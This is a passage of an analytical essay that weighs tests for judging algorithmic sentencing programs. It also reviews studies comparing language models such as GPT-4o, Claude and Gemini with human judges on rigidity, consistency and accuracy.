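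Ryberg rejects judging sentencing programs by how closely they match the sentences human judges would give, because judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge would give an offender eight months, but would have given six without some prejudice against him. A program that gave six months would score worse on this test, even though its sentence was right. Developers of medical software hope to find tumours that radiologists miss, but under this test a sentencing program could never count as better than a judge. If human sentences are correct by definition, *p*<sub>C</sub> can never be higher than *p*<sub>H</sub>, and the accuracy threshold principle could never recommend a machine.

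A better test is to prefer the program whose sentences fit the best ethical theory of punishment. Ryberg thinks this is almost a truism, but he doesn't think anyone can apply it yet. Consequentialists justify punishment by its effects, such as deterring crime, while retributivists justify it by what offenders deserve, and many philosophers hold a mixture of the two or another view.

Even a court that settled on one theory would not get an exact sentence from it. A consequentialist would need to know whether seven months in prison has better effects than six, and the evidence is nowhere near that precise. Retributivists have mostly defended relative proportionality, the idea that worse crimes should get harsher sentences. A month for theft, a year for burglary and six years for rape would satisfy this, but so would sentences half as long. A few retributivists have tried to fix particular points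 on the scale, but their frameworks are rough and other philosophers have heavily criticised them.

Ryberg's last test relies on a view that many of these theorists share, that courts punish too harshly. The criminologist Michael Tonry reviewed the research on deterrence and keeping offenders locked up, and concluded that fewer offenders should go to prison, and for shorter periods. The retributivist Andreas von Hirsch has argued that even the most serious crimes should seldom lead to more than five years in prison. So perhaps a court should simply choose the more lenient program.

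This works if one program is more lenient in every case. Ryberg gives an example in which neither is:

| | Offender A | Offender B | Offender C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 3 months | 6 months | 8 months | 17 months |
| Another program | 4 months | 3 months | 9 months | 16 months |

Ryberg asks the reader to suppose that all six sentences are too harsh. The program in the top row is more lenient to two of the three offenders, but the other program imposes less prison time overall. He knows of no retributivist who has explained how to compare them. The test also needs a lower limit on severity, because otherwise a program that fined murderers a dollar would rank best. Setting that limit requires deciding how severe a sentence ought to be, which the test was meant to avoid.

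Some comparisons are still easy, such as when a program would give every thief a life sentence and so be worse than any judge. But Ryberg expects governments to consider only programs whose sentences are close to current ones, and those are the hardest to rank.

### Douglas's panel of experts

The philosopher Thomas Douglas proposed a way to choose between programs despite the disagreement. Experts with different views of punishment would each name the best sentence for a case, and the mean or median of their answers would become the target. The better program is the one whose sentences are closer to the targets overall, across a range of cases. Douglas offers this test as a rule of thumb that is very likely to pick the right program, and does not claim that the average answer is just by definition. The test can also compare the two programs in the table above, which the leniency test cannot.

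Suppose five experts consider the same burglary and recommend 6, 9, 12, 18 and 60 months in prison. A judge gives the burglar 24 months, and a program gives him 14.

| Target | Judge's distance from it | Program's distance from it |
|---|---|---|
| Median: 12 months | 12 | **2** |
| Mean: 21 months | **3** | 7 |

The program does better when measured against the panel's median, and the judge does better when measured against its mean. The results differ because one severe expert recommends 60 months, which pulls the mean well above what the other four recommend. The median would be 12 months even if she recommended 50 years. So before anyone can use the panel to compare the program with the judge, somebody has to decide how much influence an outlier should have.

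Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms*, likes the idea of a rule of thumb but gives three reasons to doubt this one. One is that experts disagree about the type of punishment as well as the amount. Suppose the two most lenient experts in the example would order community service instead of prison. If the court counts their answers as zero months, the mean falls to 18, and the program is now closer to it than the judge. But zero is a poor measure of several hundred hours of unpaid work, and any other conversion would be just as open to dispute.

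Ryberg also argues that a compromise may be wrong according to everyone. If a consequentialist recommends one year and a retributivist three, the mean is two years, which neither thinks is just. He therefore doubts that moving towards the mean brings a court closer to the right answer.

Whether averaging two experts' sentences is better than picking one depends on how quickly mistakes get worse as they get bigger. Suppose one expert recommends one year and the other three, and they are equally likely to be right. A two-year sentence is certain to be one year off. A one-year sentence has an even chance of being exactly right or two years off, so on average it is also one year off. The compromise is better only if an error of two years is more than twice as bad as an error of one. Anyone who accepts this, as people do when they measure error by squaring each miss, has a good reason to use the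 mean. But if "deciding well" means giving the just sentence, there is no good reason to use the mean here, because it is never just, while either expert's recommendation would be just half the time.

Averaging months also ignores how strongly each expert objects to the alternatives. Thomsen imagines a judge who thinks a consequentialist theory is 55% likely to be true and a rival theory 45%. One of two sentences is slightly better according to the consequentialist theory, but horrendous according to the rival. The judge should choose the other sentence, even though she thinks the consequentialist theory is more likely. A panel that reported only months would not give her the information she needs to do this.

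Ryberg's remaining objection, which he considers perhaps the most important, is that if no theory of punishment yields a precise sentence, the experts have no answers to average. They could give numbers if pressed, but the numbers would probably come from instinct or from the sentences they are used to seeing. The average would then partly measure local custom, and a program could do well just by copying the courts.

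This is a serious problem for close comparisons, but not for every comparison. If the judge had given the burglar ten years, that sentence would be further than the program's from all five recommendations, so it wouldn't matter whether the court used the mean or the median. Douglas's test seems good enough to identify a judge or a program whose sentences are far from the recommended ones, but it can't settle a choice between 14 months and 24.

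### Past sentences and penal populism

A developer could skip the theory and train a program on past sentences, but Thomsen explains that this is riskier than it looks. Machine learning works well when the records contain the right answers, as old weather observations do when they show whether it rained. Court records show which sentences judges imposed, but not whether those sentences were just.

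Suppose the just sentence for some crime is two years, but judges have given between three and five, with an average of four. A program trained on their decisions might give everyone four. Thomsen calls such training practically pointless, since at best it would reproduce the injustice a little more efficiently and consistently. That is slightly too harsh, because consistency has some value, and people who would have got five years would serve less. But those who would have got three would serve more, and after a decade of identical sentences, four years might start to look like the natural punishment.

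Ryberg finds it implausible to defend past sentences by appealing to equal treatment. It may seem unfair to give this year's offenders two years if last year's got four, but he objects that this reasoning would require courts to go on overpunishing people just because they had overpunished others.

He also describes a dilemma for anyone building such a program. If it learns from real sentences, courts could use it, but it may not improve on what they do now. If it learns from the sentences that philosophers consider just, it might improve sentencing, but few politicians would accept it. A program that followed von Hirsch's five-year limit would radically change punishment in every Western country.

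Thomsen would have people write the rules by hand, and he worries most about who would control that process. *Penal populism* is the political use of uninformed public demands for harsher punishment. He thinks it has helped make sentences harsher in some countries for decades, and that judges there have used their discretion to soften the effect. A program would have no such discretion. Suppose a new law recommends six years for an offence, and judges find enough mitigating circumstances to bring the average down to four. A program that gave the circumstances only the weight the law intended might impose six. It would apply the law more accurately than the judges, but its sentences would be less just if the law was too harsh.

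Politicians can already take away a judge's discretion without a computer by setting mandatory minimum sentences, as Lois Forer found when a higher court made her impose one. A program would extend the same control to every sentence, including minor ones that no legislature has set. But its rules could be public, so voters could see exactly how severe they were. That would help only where voters want less severe sentences than politicians offer, and penal populism exists because politicians believe voters want more severe ones.

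A program might not make punishment uniform either. Thomsen notes that prosecutors can often charge the same act as any of several offences, which may carry very different sentences. If a program fixed the sentence for each offence, a prosecutor's choice of charge could largely determine the punishment. Variation between prosecutors would then replace some of the variation between judges, and prosecutors choose with less public scrutiny.

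### Language models and the letter of the law

Thomsen had in mind a program with explicit rules. A language model can instead read a whole case file and write a judgment. Researchers have begun to give models cases that human judges have also decided.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions: the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same legal question) or departed from it. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent had little effect on them. The opposite was true of GPT-4o and of law students who had done the same experiment.

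Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary they had another language model draft, describes how they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. It still followed precedent, and when it mentioned the sympathetic facts, it treated them as legally irrelevant.

GPT-4o did better than the judges if deciding well means following the law. Posner and Saran suspect that it was still the worse judge. They argue that good judges depart from a rule when following it would have bad results, so this apparent weakness is "actually a strength". They also argue that a model that decides like a student must be worse than professional judges, unless students are better judges than professionals. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, reports that this last argument "cracked us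 up".

This argument is amusing but not very convincing. Students are worse than judges at many things, but when they ignore a war criminal's charm, they may be doing what judges are supposed to do. The study also had only 31 judges across four versions of the case, or about eight per version.

More importantly, the experiment shows that sympathy influenced the judges, but not that it improved their decisions. To show that it did, researchers would need to compare cases where the rule has bad results with cases where it doesn't, and find that judges depart from the rule mainly when the results are bad. Bail judges also believed they had good reasons to overrule a risk tool, but most of them would have done better to follow it.

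University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a 2026 lecture in which Posner described a later experiment, on which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent answers and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner thinks even this consistency and accuracy may be a weakness, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

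For this kind of question, the answcould reasonably be yes. Misreading the facts is never wise, though departing from a harsh rule may be. Both parties to a contract need to know which law governs it, and they can plan much better if every judge gives the same answer. When the law settles the question and nobody thinks the result unjust, deciding well is almost entirely a matter of applying the law correctly.

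Sentencing is different because the law often requires judges to consider an offender's remorse, illness or family. A model that ignored these would make a legal mistake as well as a moral one. The war crimes experiment does not show that a model would ignore them, because the sympathetic facts in that experiment had no bearing on the legal question. A fairer test for sentencing would include both mitigating and legally irrelevant facts, to see whether judges and models respond only to the mitigating ones.

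Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, examined the tension between rules and circumstances more broadly. In six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models were more rigid than the people, and their decisions varied less. Posner attributes this kind of rigidity to models learning from the "official story" of the law, the formal reasons that judges publish, without access to what motivates the judges. If he is right, more capable models trained on the same texts may be just as rigid.

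### Consistent sentences

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study, compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Nobody knows the correct sentences, so the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark, and all the models deviated less from it than the judges themselves. The researchers reason that a model that deviates less from this average is also closer than the judges to any plausible correct sentence.

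That conclusion does not follow, because a model can be closer than the judges to their average sentence and still be further from the just one. In the earlier example, half of the judges give three years and half give seven, so their average is five and every judge is two years from it. A model that always gives six years is only one year from that average. But if the just sentence is three years, the model is always three years too harsh, while half of the judges are right and the other half are four years too harsh, an average error of two years. The model also does worse if the errors are squared, with an average of 9 compared with 8 for the judges.

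This could happen wherever courts overpunish and a model is slightly harsher than they are. A model that always gave four years would also be one year from the judges' average, but it would be only one year from the just sentence, so it would easily beat the judges. The benchmark cannot distinguish this model, which would make punishment more just, from the harsher one, which would make it less just.

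The benchmark also rewards a model for not varying. A program that ignored the case and always printed "five years" would match these judges' average perfectly. Two cases are too few to rule this out. Researchers would need many cases of different seriousness, so that a model could do well only by responding to the facts.

A court also cannot assume that a model will be consistent. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes research by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who found that the same model, given the same facts and law, often reached different conclusions on hard legal questions. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes a larger project, in which a researcher named Chen put more than 800,000 queries about legal interpretation to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that their answers were inconsistent over time. If a company updated its model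 between two hearings, two people who committed the same crime could get different sentences.

Consistency can also hide a shared mistake. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports an experiment in which models acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and needed more persuading to convict, but they had the same psychological biases. Because human jurors vary more, one of them may object to a biased argument that a dozen copies of one model might all accept.

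Treating like cases alike still has value apart from accuracy. If two men commit the same robbery and one gets three years while the other gets seven, the second has a complaint even if nobody knows what the right sentence was. But a court could answer his complaint by giving both men three years, or seven, or twenty. Like the retributivists' relative proportionality, consistency limits how much sentences may differ but not how severe they are overall.

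Posner told his audience that even if a case is so close that it comes down to a coin toss, a human should do the tossing "so we can argue about it". Courts have not always tolerated coin tossing, and Virginia's Supreme Court once removed a judge partly for doing it in a custody dispute. Posner's point about arguing is more persuasive, because when judges openly disagree about a type of case, appeal courts and legislatures can see that the law is unsettled and respond. A single model that gave every offender the same sentence would remove the unfairness of inconsistent sentencing, but it would also remove this evidence that the law is unsettled.

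A court could reduce the unfairness without losing the signal. A program could show the judge the range of sentences that her colleagues have given for similar crimes, and she would have to publish her reasons whenever she went outside it. This should make it less common for one judge to give three years and another seven for the same robbery, and nobody would have to claim that five years was just. But if courts have been overpunishing, the whole range will be too high, and the program could not detect this.
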